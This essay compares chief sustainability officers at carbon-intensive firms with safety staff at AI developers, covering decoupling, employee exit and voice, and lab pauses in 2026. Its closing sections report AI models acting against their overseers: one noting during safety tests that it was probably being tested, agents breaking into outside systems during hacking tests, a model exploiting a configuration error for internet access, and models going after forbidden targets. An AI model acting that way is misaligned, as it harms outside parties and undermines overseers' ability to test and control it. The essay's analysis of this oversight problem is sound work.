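The units are hard to interpret, however, because they are scores on standardised ratings. If a unit were one concern on KLD's list, the reduction of 3.338 would be more concerns than the average company in the sample of Peters and colleagues had to begin with. Nobody can convert these units into tonnes of pollution. A rating may also give a company the same credit for ending a polluting practice whether the practice was large or small.

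### Why the answers differ

Kanashiro and Rivera measured physical quantities of chemicals, while the other two studies used ratings compiled by outside analysts. Peters and colleagues used only KLD's lists of environmental concerns, because earlier research had found that these tracked actual performance and KLD's lists of environmental strengths did not. If that is right, the increase in good deeds that Fu and colleagues report is the smaller of their two effects and also the less trustworthy.

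A rating can also improve because of the appointment itself. *Chief Sustainability Officer's Impact on Environmental, Social, and Governance Performance Measures*, a conference paper from October 2025, finds that companies with a CSO have higher environmental, social and governance ratings, and that the total rating goes up in the first year. A new executive is unlikely to have changed a company's factories in that time, since a single large capital project can take more than a year to win approval. More likely, the company began to publish better information, or the raters gave credit for having a CSO. According to Peters and colleagues, the administrators of the Dow Jones Sustainability Index appear to count the post in a company's favour.

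The period studied matters too, because few companies had a CSO before 2004 and the pioneers may have been unusual. Fu and colleagues used data up to 2014, by which time 90 S&P 500 companies had a CSO, up from 25 ten years earlier, according to INSEAD Knowledge. A longer period also gives each CSO more time to have an effect. In the study by Peters and colleagues, the gains took at least three years to appear.

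Reverse causation is the hardest problem in measuring the effect of chief sustainability officers (CSOs). A company with a pollution problem has more reason to appoint a CSO, so CSOs will tend to be at dirty companies even if they reduce pollution. In a hypothetical group of ten companies, five emit 100 units each and five emit 20. Four of the dirty companies and one of the clean ones appoint a CSO, and every CSO cuts emissions by 10%. The companies with a CSO now emit about 76 units on average and the rest emit 36. A direct comparison would wrongly suggest that CSOs roughly double emissions.

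Kanashiro and Rivera matched each company that had a chief sustainability officer (CSO) to similar companies without one, and their results held for changes in toxic releases as well as for levels. That rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that companies appointed CSOs because they already polluted heavily. But matching only works on things a researcher can observe, and a company may appoint a CSO because its managers expect next year's figures to be bad.

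Peters and colleagues found that older companies and those with foreign operations in their data were more likely to appoint a CSO. Companies with more concerns were not clearly more likely to do so after the researchers allowed for other factors. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Catch Up with the Good and Stay Away from the Bad* that chief executives respond to their competitors. They see a threat to their company's standing when rivals' conduct improves, and misconduct by rivals can also draw attention to the subject. An appointment made for this reason reflects industry-wide changes that may affect emissions even without a CSO.

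A more recent analysis provides better evidence of cause and effect, and it contradicts Kanashiro and Rivera. It compares changes in toxic releases from 2000 to 2020 at individual American factories whose owner appointed a CSO with changes at other factories over the same years. The estimated effect of appointing a CSO was a 20% reduction in releases relative to the trend at the other factories. The factories seem to have achieved this partly by using fewer toxic materials. The reduction was especially large in poorer and minority communities, which tend to have the dirtiest plants.

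This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the appointments, which could be wrong if companies appoint a CSO just as they are about to modernise. It is still a better design than comparing companies with and without a CSO, and it uses physical quantities. I therefore don't read the American studies as showing that CSOs achieve nothing.

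The clearest success appears to involve a kind of pollution that a factory can reduce without cutting output. A plant can switch to a less toxic solvent and sell the same product, but an oil producer has no equivalent switch for most of the carbon it is responsible for.

### Studies that measure carbon

Only a few recent studies measure greenhouse gas emissions, and fewer still look at CSOs. The largest, Toukabri's *Chief Sustainability Officer (CSO) power and sustainability-based compensation for climate change disclosure* (2024), covers 18,834 company-years from 33 countries between 2011 and 2021. Companies with a CSO in the top management team disclosed more about climate change. Emissions intensity fell gradually across the whole sample, but the main result for CSOs concerns disclosure. Better disclosure is useful to investors and regulators, but it reduces emissions only if they act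 on it.

*The Impact of Chief Sustainability Officers on Environmental Performance* (2023) covers Korean listed companies from 2017 to 2020 and doesn't measure carbon separately. It found that companies' sustainability practices accounted for the entire link between having a CSO and environmental performance. This is what one would expect if CSOs work by getting particular things done, and it implies that a CSO whose proposals fail has no effect.

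Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) studied net zero targets, which CSOs help to write. They compared companies that adopted targets at different times with similar companies that had not, and found little evidence of large or immediate cuts in emissions. The targets are for the middle of the century, so a slow start doesn't mean they will be missed. But companies have to start cutting emissions at some point, and the five Australian companies had abandoned much of their climate work within ten years.

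Who holds power in a firm may matter more than who holds the title of sustainability officer. Kwabi, Adamolekun and Kyiu, in *CEO power and firm decarbonisation efforts* (2025), studied 899 firms in 26 countries from 2000 to 2021. They measured power mainly by the chief executive's share of the top executives' total pay. Firms with more powerful chief executives emitted less carbon, and the difference was larger in carbon-intensive industries. They also found that climate legislation could speed up emissions cuts.

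Pay is a rough measure of power, and a firm can lower its reported emissions by selling a coal plant. Still, the result fits what CSOs say about their jobs. If a company cuts emissions when its chief executive wants to and has the power to insist, a CSO's best chance of reducing them may be to persuade the chief executive.

All these measures leave out most of an oil company's emissions. Toukabri counted only Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions, as did Kwabi and colleagues. For the oil producer described earlier, they would count the 10 units from its own operations but not the 90 from its customers.

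### Two kinds of decoupling

In 2012 the sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two ways an organisation's stated commitments can fail to produce results. In policy–practice decoupling, the organisation doesn't carry out its policy, as when a company announces an energy-saving programme and never funds it. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation carries out its policy faithfully, but the policy does little to achieve its purpose, as when a company funds the programme, trains the staff and fills in the forms while its emissions keep rising.

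An analysis of 15,876 company-years in 22 European countries found that executive pay was associated with better processes for managing greenhouse gas but had no significant effect on the emissions themselves. Another analysis, using companies' reports from 2015 to 2024, looked at chief executives' bonuses linked to environmental targets and found no evidence of a sizeable fall in Scope 1 emissions. The executives may well have earned those bonuses honestly, by meeting targets that had little to do with total emissions.

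Bromley and Powell thought that means–ends decoupling would spread as outside scrutiny increased. An organisation under inspection can't easily ignore its own policy, so it carries the policy out whether or not it works. Outside pressure can therefore close the gap between policy and practice, and give people more work, without closing the gap between practice and results.

If reports are right that OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team the computing power it promised, that was policy–practice decoupling. The second kind of decoupling may be the bigger danger for safety frameworks. A developer can run every test its framework requires, on time and in good faith, and still fail to measure the danger. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it was probably being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a good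 result is weaker evidence about how it will behave in use, however carefully the staff ran the test.

### Intensity and totals

Much means–ends decoupling in climate policy occurs because output grows faster than emissions intensity falls. Suppose a company cuts its emissions intensity by a respectable 3% a year while its output grows by 5% a year. After ten years, its intensity is 74% of what it was (0.97¹⁰) and its output is 163% of what it was (1.05¹⁰), so its absolute emissions have risen by about 20%.

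The sustainability report can truthfully announce a 26% improvement in emissions intensity, but the company would have had to cut intensity by about 4.8% a year to keep total emissions level. Halving total emissions in ten years would have required cuts of about 11% a year, which few measures with a three-year payback could achieve.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. If a developer halves the rate of serious incidents per task while its customers give its models four times as many tasks, the number of incidents doubles, so more people get hurt even though the developer's safety staff have made each task safer. For example, a billion tasks at one incident per 100,000 produce 10,000 incidents, while four billion tasks at one per 200,000 produce 20,000.

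Even without growth, a small rate can amount to many people. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It was then reporting 800 million weekly users, so that comes to about 1.2 million people. The figure measures users' distress, not the model's mistakes, but it shows how many people depend on the model answering well.

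Total harm is not always the right measure. Four times as many tasks also bring more benefit, and a customer choosing a product reasonably cares about the rate of harm per task. That rate can also fall faster than use grows. Airlines carry many times more passengers than they did in the early 1970s, and fewer people die in crashes each year. But for a disaster that must never happen, the number of tasks also matters. If the risk over some period is 5%, halving the chance per task and quadrupling the tasks raises it to nearly 10%.

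### What an equivalent study of AI safety staff would need

No published study appears to connect how many safety staff an AI developer has, or how much it spends on them, with how often its models cause harm. A regression like Kanashiro and Rivera's would not work, because they had 123 companies and there are perhaps ten leading AI developers. The companies that worry most about their models, or have the most dangerous ones, probably hire the most safety staff, so the same reverse causation would appear.

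AI incidents are also harder to detect than toxic releases. Suppose a developer's models cause 100 serious incidents in a year, and its staff notice and report 20. The company then hires more people, incidents fall to 80, and the larger team notices and reports 40. Reported incidents have doubled even though actual incidents have fallen by a fifth.

A usable test would need someone outside the company to count incidents, and differences in staffing that don't depend on danger. A developer could create those differences by randomly choosing 20 of its next 40 product launches to get several extra weeks of testers' time, then comparing incidents over the following six months. If a typical launch leads to five serious incidents and the extra testing halves them, the two groups would have about 100 and 50, a difference too large to be luck in most circumstances. If a typical launch leads to 0.1,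 they would have about two and one, which is too small a difference to tell whether the testing helped.

An experiment could show whether testers prevent ordinary failures, but would be unlikely to show whether they prevent rare disasters. To study those, researchers would have to count near misses, such as cases where a safeguard caught a model trying to get round its restrictions. The incident reports that California's SB 53 requires might supply some of the data, but the state is due to publish them in anonymised and combined form, so outsiders couldn't match them to any one company's staffing.

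### The AI Safety Index

The closest thing to KLD's ratings is the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected public information on eight developers, along with companies' answers to a questionnaire. It sorted this material into 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. A panel of outside experts then graded each company in each area using US letter grades.

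Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, got a D or a D-. On existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems more capable than people, no company scored above a D.

The three companies with the best grades also have large, well-known safety teams. Safety staff may improve safety, but this pattern would appear even if they didn't, because the index partly grades what they produce. A company that publishes a framework, a whistleblowing policy and a long report on each model will get a better grade than one that doesn't, however its models behave. The index does measure some model behavior, mainly under current harms, using published benchmark results. The rest of it mostly resembles KLD's lists of strengths, which tracked environmental performance less closely than KLD's lists of concerns did.

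The panel is small, and the institute chose its members and the indicators. The institute also campaigns, which gives critics a reason to distrust its low grades, though they would have a similar reason to distrust high grades from an industry group. The index is still useful for showing which companies have no written plan, and neither kind of decoupling can occur at a developer without a policy.

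### Whether regulation could play the same part

Kanashiro and Rivera's exception raises the hope that regulation could make AI safety staff more effective, as it seems to have done for CSOs at strictly regulated companies. But compulsory disclosure was evidently not enough to make the CSO useful. Every company in their sample already had to report its toxic releases to the government, which published them, and companies with a CSO still polluted more. Laws that only require AI developers to publish a framework and report incidents look more like that reporting rule than like strict regulation.

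Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires audits of AI developers from 2028. An auditor who can read internal records should make policy–practice decoupling much harder to hide. Safety managers would also be able to tell colleagues that the auditor will ask, an argument that is hard to brush aside. The effect on means–ends decoupling depends on the standard auditors use. If it is the company's own framework, a company could pass by weakening the framework first. Anthropic, for example, could have removed its general promise to pause and passed an audit a month later. Auditors also depend on fees from the companies they audit, a familiar weakness of financial audits.

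The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model, require changes, and restrict a model or take it off the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are too new for anyone to have studied their effect.

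The power to remove a model from the market helps safety staff more than the power to fine. Suppose a developer has revenue of $50 billion, a quarter of it from Europe, and its safety team proposes a measure that costs $200 million. The largest possible fine is $1.5 billion. If skipping the measure brings a 5% chance of that fine, the expected cost is $75 million, and the finance department can sensibly refuse. If it brings a 5% chance of losing the European market for a year, the expected loss of revenue is $625 million, and the team has a business case. The real figure would be lower, because revenue isn't profit. The carbon price gave the cement works manager a business case in the same way.

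The newer study of American factories found that CSOs reduced toxic releases by a fifth on average, so strict regulation may matter less than Kanashiro and Rivera's result suggests. It is also possible that strict regulation caused the cleanup and the CSO only organised it. In that case, AI safety staff under a strict law would be useful in much the same way as a good tax department, which would still be a reason to want both the law and the staff.

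The European law mainly covers models that a developer places on the European market. It may largely exclude a model that only the developer's own researchers use to help them build the next one. This gap concerns Anthropic's research threshold.

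## Refusing, resigning and speaking out

A sustainability manager who has lost the argument, and has no law to back her up, can drop the subject, refuse to take part, complain more loudly or leave. Some of the Australian managers whom Wright, Nyberg and Grant interviewed for their 2012 study had reached this point. A few had opposed proposals they thought harmful, and others had left. One man resigned when an energy company bought the consultancy he worked for. Resigning kept him out of work he objected to, but it probably could not have changed anything else, because the sale had already gone through.

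### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave these choices their usual names in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that makes people put off leaving and complain first.

Employees' objections have more influence when the employer believes they might leave, but only up to what their departure would cost. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $300 million a month, and losing one researcher would delay it by a day, at a cost of about $10 million. If she has an even chance of leaving, keeping her is worth up to $5 million. The developer might give her a better-funded project, but it would not delay the model by a month because she asked. If a hundred researchers make the same demand, and there is an even chance that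 they would all leave and delay the model by three months, keeping them is worth up to $450 million, which is more than the $300 million cost of a one-month delay.

A sustainability manager at an oil company has almost no leverage from threatening to withhold her work, because the wells produce as much without her. A safety researcher may be in the same position. If she leaves, training continues, perhaps a little faster without her tests, unless the company's rules or the law require them. An engineer who trains the models has more leverage.

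In November 2023 OpenAI's staff showed how strong a collective threat can be. More than 700 of about 770 employees said they might leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated Sam Altman. He was back within days. Many of them also had money at stake, because they held shares they expected to sell soon at a high price. A threat to leave together works for goals that most of the staff share, and the safety team is a minority.

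Hirschman also noticed that the people who care most about quality tend to leave first. When Nigeria's railways declined, the customers with the most to complain about switched to lorries, and the managers faced less pressure to improve. The same can happen in a workforce. Suppose 20 people in a company of 100 would object to a dangerous product, and 10 of them resign. If one in ten of their replacements would object, the company will have 11 objectors. The chief executive then receives roughly half as many complaints and may conclude that people are happier.

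People who stay and object from inside risk being heard without changing anything. Drawing on an insider's account of President Johnson's government, Hirschman described how officials with doubts about the Vietnam War became house critics, whose colleagues expected their objections, listened politely and carried on. This made everyone feel that the government had heard both sides.

Leaving does not remove the danger, either. A passenger who gives up on a bad railway no longer has to ride it, but someone who leaves an oil company still lives in a warming climate. Hirschman saw that the argument for staying can then get stronger as the organisation gets worse, since there is more harm to prevent. A person can follow that reasoning for an entire career because it includes no point at which to leave.

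### Shell's clean-energy executives

In December 2020 the *Financial Times* reported that several clean-energy executives were leaving Shell amid a dispute over how quickly the company should reduce its dependence on oil and gas. They included Marc van Gerven, who ran solar, storage and onshore wind, and Dorine Bosman, who ran offshore wind. They made no joint demand. The newspaper's sources said some executives wanted a faster shift, but top management preferred to stay closer to the existing course.

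Shell published its new strategy two months later. It planned to spend $2 billion to $3 billion a year on renewables and energy services, and about $8 billion a year on finding and producing oil and gas. By the end of 2021 it had also adopted its 2030 target for its own operations and pulled out of Cambo, a proposed oil field off Shetland. On paper, Shell was doing more for the climate a year after the departures than before them. But the Dutch court order of May 2021 is a much more likely reason for the new target than the loss of a few executives.

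In September 2023, after Wael Sawan had begun to shift money back towards oil and gas, two of the employees who had stayed published an internal letter urging him not to cut investment in renewables. A month later Shell said that it would cut about 15% of the jobs in its low-carbon solutions division. The earlier departures probably didn't change the outcome. A head of offshore wind with a seat in the right meetings might have argued better than two employees on the company intranet, but Sawan was answering to shareholders who wanted higher returns and would probably have overruled her too.

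### Amazon Employees for Climate Justice

Amazon pays many of its office staff partly in shares, and in late 2018 a group of them used those shares to file a shareholder proposal on climate change. In April 2019 they published an open letter to Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, and the board, which more than 8,700 employees eventually signed by name. They wanted a company-wide climate plan and an end to custom cloud-computing services that help oil companies find and extract more oil. Shareholders voted the proposal down in May, with about 30% in favour.

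The group then called a walkout for 20 September 2019, demanding zero emissions by 2030. The day before, Bezos announced the Climate Pledge, under which Amazon would reach net zero by 2040, and ordered 100,000 electric delivery vans. He refused to stop serving oil companies, saying they needed good tools for their own transition. Thousands of employees still walked out the next day.

In April 2020, Amazon dismissed two of the group's leaders, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa. It had earlier warned some members for speaking about the company without permission, and more than 350 employees had together broken the rule against doing so by publishing criticism under their own names. Cunningham and Costa had also supported warehouse workers worried about Covid-19. Amazon said they had repeatedly broken internal policies. It later settled a complaint before the federal labour board, agreeing to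 pay them lost wages.

Tim Bray, a vice-president in Amazon's cloud division, resigned over the dismissals after raising them internally. He wrote that leaving would probably cost him more than a million dollars, and that staying would have meant approving actions he despised. Amazon did not reinstate anyone because of his resignation.

Amazon's emissions rose 19% in 2020, as the pandemic drove people to shop online, though its emissions per dollar of sales fell 16%. The employees had won a target and the vans, but no commitment that required Amazon to turn down business. In November 2025 the group organised another letter, this time about Amazon's rush into AI, which more than 1,000 employees signed anonymously.

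### Microsoft and the oil producers

Holly Alpine ran an environmental programme for the communities around Microsoft's data centres, and her husband Will worked on AI there. She helped build an employee sustainability network that grew to about 10,000 members. For several years the two pressed Microsoft to limit its sales of AI and cloud services for extracting oil and gas, and to account for the emissions those sales made possible.

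Microsoft's contract with ExxonMobil shows why the network's members cared. In 2019 the companies said that their work in Texas and New Mexico could raise output by as much as 50,000 barrels of oil equivalent a day by 2025. Burning that much would emit a little over 6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. This is an upper limit on the added emissions, because some of the oil would have replaced oil from elsewhere. Microsoft promised in 2020 to become carbon negative by 2030, but it doesn't count those emissions in its own footprint. Making every Microsoft office more efficient would not have offset them.

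Executives met the employees, and in March 2022 Microsoft published principles for its work with energy companies. Microsoft would give specialised help with extraction only to companies that had publicly committed to net zero. Many big producers already had such a commitment, often covering only their own operations, and ExxonMobil had announced one that January. Microsoft could therefore keep most of the customers the Alpines objected to.

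Both of the Alpines had left Microsoft by early 2024 and began to campaign from outside, describing their efforts to reporters at Grist and *The Atlantic*. That December, roughly a tenth of shareholder votes supported a proposal asking Microsoft to report on the risks of selling AI for oil and gas production. Microsoft maintained that energy companies need good technology while they change, and it was still selling to them a year after the couple left. The Alpines got more public attention for the issue after leaving than they had in years of internal meetings, though they could hardly have known so much about the contracts if they had never worked there.

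### *Pacing the Frontier*

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that AI research may soon be largely automated, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that each company and country faces heavy pressure not to slow down alone. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and soon had more than 1,200.

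The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development later, but not to slow it now. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, this let people sign whether or not they thought it was time to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, and that signatories disagreed a good deal. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

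Amazon's employees made demands of their chief executive, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed this letter alongside his staff. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, as did Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI when its Superalignment team ended and was now an Anthropic employee. Signing took little courage, at least at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed too, and the signatories didn't ask their employers to give up anything.

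OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Altman suggested in an interview that the industry might have to pace development, and that Meta declined to comment although some of its senior researchers had signed. Within about a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who were among the outside specialists trying to turn the request into rules, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which tentatively proposes slowing American developers first and then extending the arrangement abroad.

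By mid-November pacing was popular but still vague. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls the consensus fragile and says no one knows how pacing would work. The signatories had appealed to the government, but Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, describes President Trump as strongly opposed to pacing and to any binding regulation of AI. Democrats won large majorities in November's elections, but overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower measures, including protection for AI staff who report dangers.

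### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. He did this work at OpenAI for about three years and moved to Anthropic in May 2026, partly because of its reputation for safety. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to a safety job. He decided against it, saying that "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race."

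He resigned publicly on 8 September, accusing both companies of racing towards self-improving AI and gambling with everyone's lives. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish report with most of his statement, shows he was hopeful about agreements between American developers. He thought preventing a global race might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also urged researchers at these companies to use the moment to demand different conditions instead of telling themselves that it was all happening anyway. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he accepted his departure would not slow the race.

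The most surprising response came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Hubinger said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, he also put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but was not on track to solve alignment for superintelligence.

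Hubinger wrote this publicly while working at Anthropic, which deserves some credit for allowing it. Amazon threatened to fire employees for saying far less about warehouses and oil contracts. Hubinger's case would also fit Hirschman's house critic, an insider whom everyone expects to worry and whose worry doesn't stop the work. The two explanations are hard to tell apart without knowing what his criticism changes inside the company.

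Coxon testified before the New York City Council on 5 October. News.at's *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026) reports that he called the companies extremely reckless and said that nobody knows how to prevent models from developing goals of their own. On 19 November, as Anthropic's shares began trading, he joined protesters outside its headquarters calling for a ban on models that build their successors without people. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI had become a political rather than a technical problem. He would have liked to do safety research but thought there was too little time.

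Other people had similar fears and kept their jobs. Five days later, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on more than two dozen sources who believed AI's power was outgrowing human control. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises her findings. Some sources wanted future models kept for internal use, some wanted training to stop, and some feared executives would put profit first. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that it might hold back releases even at a cost. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. The sources were unnamed, which makes it hard for an employer to negotiate with them.

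### Numbers, replacements, secrets and shares

AI staff have been more likely to sign than sustainability-minded staff elsewhere. Mowshowitz quotes Andrew Trask, who compared signatures with LinkedIn headcounts and found 546 signatories among Anthropic's 5,567 employees (9.8%), 350 of 10,473 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 of 10,219 at Google's AI operations (1.9%). Amazon's 8,700 signatories in 2019 were about 1.3% of its roughly 650,000 employees, but the share among office staff was much higher because most employees worked in warehouses. The Amazon signatories also took more of a risk, since they were criticising their own employer.

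Each departure matters more in a small workforce, and few people know how to train the largest models. Coxon's skills were harder to replace than those of a wind-farm executive, and unlike the executive, he worked on the product he was protesting. This advantage may not last, because Anthropic expects AI to take over more of its research, and the more AI does, the less a researcher's departure hurts the company. Researchers who intend to threaten to resign therefore have a reason to do so soon.

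People who leave can also add to the problem. Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, the month of the Shell reports, and founded Anthropic with several former colleagues the next year. A researcher who leaves an AI developer to found a more careful one adds another competitor, whereas an executive who leaves Shell for a wind-power company adds clean energy.

AI staff have faced stricter confidentiality terms than anyone in the sustainability cases. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there, refused, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned shares, and it released most former employees from the promise. Kokotajlo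 went on to lead the AI Futures Project, which published the proposals of Lifland and colleagues. Coxon consulted him before resigning.

California's SB 53 now protects some AI employees who report catastrophic dangers, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. It would cover a safety tester but probably not a pretraining researcher like Coxon. An oil company's sustainability manager has less to reveal than an AI employee, because anyone can estimate the emissions from the oil the company sells. The public may learn that a model behaves dangerously only if an employee reports it, so an AI employee's promise of silence harms the public more.

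Owning shares can make it easier for safety staff to resign, but it can also bias them against delaying a model. Coxon left before his Anthropic shares vested, when most of his former colleagues were about to become multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). He kept a stake in OpenAI, called it "blood money", admitted that he liked money, and a few days later promised to give all of it to AI safety organisations. Someone with $10 million in shares can afford to resign on principle, which few sustainability managers can. But if a long delay to the next model lowered the share price by 10%, she would lose $1 million, so she may find the arguments against delay more convincing than she otherwise would.

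### What the employers would probably have done anyway

Amazon would probably have set a company-wide climate target within a few years even without the employees' letter. In February 2019 it had already promised to make half its shipments carbon neutral by 2030, though the employees had filed their shareholder proposal by then and may have influenced that promise too. They probably determined at least the timing of the company-wide target, which Amazon announced the day before their walkout.

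Anthropic conceded little by endorsing *Pacing the Frontier* in July, since it had published research in June pointing to the need for tools to slow development. OpenAI's statement was a bigger step, but it came a week after the company disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company. Altman cited that incident as a reason to think about pace, and he would probably have said much the same if nobody had signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

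Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei promised to let in outside evaluators. That is very little time to prepare such a commitment, so the plan was probably already under way, though the damaging resignation may have hurried it. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised.

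Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run also has other explanations. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company acted to improve security and alignment, not because of any incident. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus on 26 October, four weeks before the Axios report on worried staff. In the prospectus, Anthropic gave the purpose as protecting against theft, and a company worth over a trillion dollars has a commercial reason to protect its models. Staff may have pressed for the delay in private, but nobody outside the company has a record of this, or of when training would otherwise have begun.

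## Where AI developers differ from carbon-intensive firms

Sustainability managers' results are a guide to what AI safety staff will achieve only if AI developers and carbon-intensive firms respond to similar pressures, and in several respects they don't. Some of the differences should give safety staff more influence than a sustainability manager has at an oil company, and others less. People could argue about this only in the abstract until the second half of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their training and OpenAI held back a model it had planned to release.

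### Disobedience is a product defect

Oil refiners pay more for light, low-sulphur crude, but they generally don't pay more for crude from fields that capture waste gas instead of burning it off. An oil company's customers therefore give its sustainability manager no help. An AI developer's customers do share some of its safety staff's concerns. For example, a business that gives an AI agent access to its files wants the agent to keep to the task and stop when told to.

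OpenAI has begun to advertise safety improvements in its models. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published as the company prepared to release its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, describes a test that combined very hard hacking tasks with tempting targets the model was not supposed to touch. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after those targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra was also much better at hacking. The staff behind the improvement could present it as a selling point, as alignment researchers once did with human feedback. But OpenAI wrote and scored the test itself and modelled it on a failure it already knew about, so the result is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure.

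On 28 September Reuters, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, said that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the best evidence that the difference matters, because customers would also have met the fault that worried the testers, probably at their own expense.

Other safeguards make the product worse. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including cyber defense. Suppose that ten out of a million tasks come from people planning an attack, and a monitor stops nine of those and wrongly stops 1% of the rest. It prevents nine attacks on strangers but interrupts about 10,000 tasks for paying customers. The staff who run that monitor have much the same problem as a sustainability manager.

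Customers can't complain about a fault nobody has seen, as with the hidden sabotage described earlier. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for such misalignment, including a hacking exercise deliberately misconfigured to have no permitted solution. This difference should therefore strengthen insiders a good deal when disobedience shows up in ordinary use, but very little when the danger is misuse or something the tests miss.

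### Harm that reaches the company within weeks

Emissions from an oilfield spread through the whole atmosphere and do their damage over centuries, whereas some of the harm AI does affects the developer quickly. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and OpenAI had to respond at once. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published by OpenAI, reports that the company stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then reviewed each piece of work to decide whether it could safely resume. OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success.

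OpenAI and Anthropic took five steps of this kind between August and November:

| Step | Trigger | Length and what resumed | What probably drove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release (August) | The Hugging Face break-in, and early signs that Astra could attack well-defended systems unaided | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August, and some small experiments longer | A public incident |
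| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments (August) | Its models had entered real computer systems during hacking tests | Several weeks; work resumed under new containment rules | Incidents that it looked for after OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | A research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access | 11 days; training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred | An incident, while outsiders were already watching |
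| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra's release (September) | Poor results in internal tests | Open-ended when Reuters reported it | Internal testing |
| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model (November) | None, according to Amodei | At least six weeks, until January | Unclear |

Safety staff don't seem to have started any of the three training pauses in August and September. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models reached real systems because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured, and a fourth that the UK government's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests. Members of Congress noted in a letter published by Rep. Casar's office that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed its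 own failure. The members doubted that Anthropic's systems would ever have caught the incidents on their own.

Once work had stopped, safety and security staff had more say over the terms for restarting it. Anthropic temporarily reassigned 150 product engineers to security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Sustainability managers rarely get that many extra staff.

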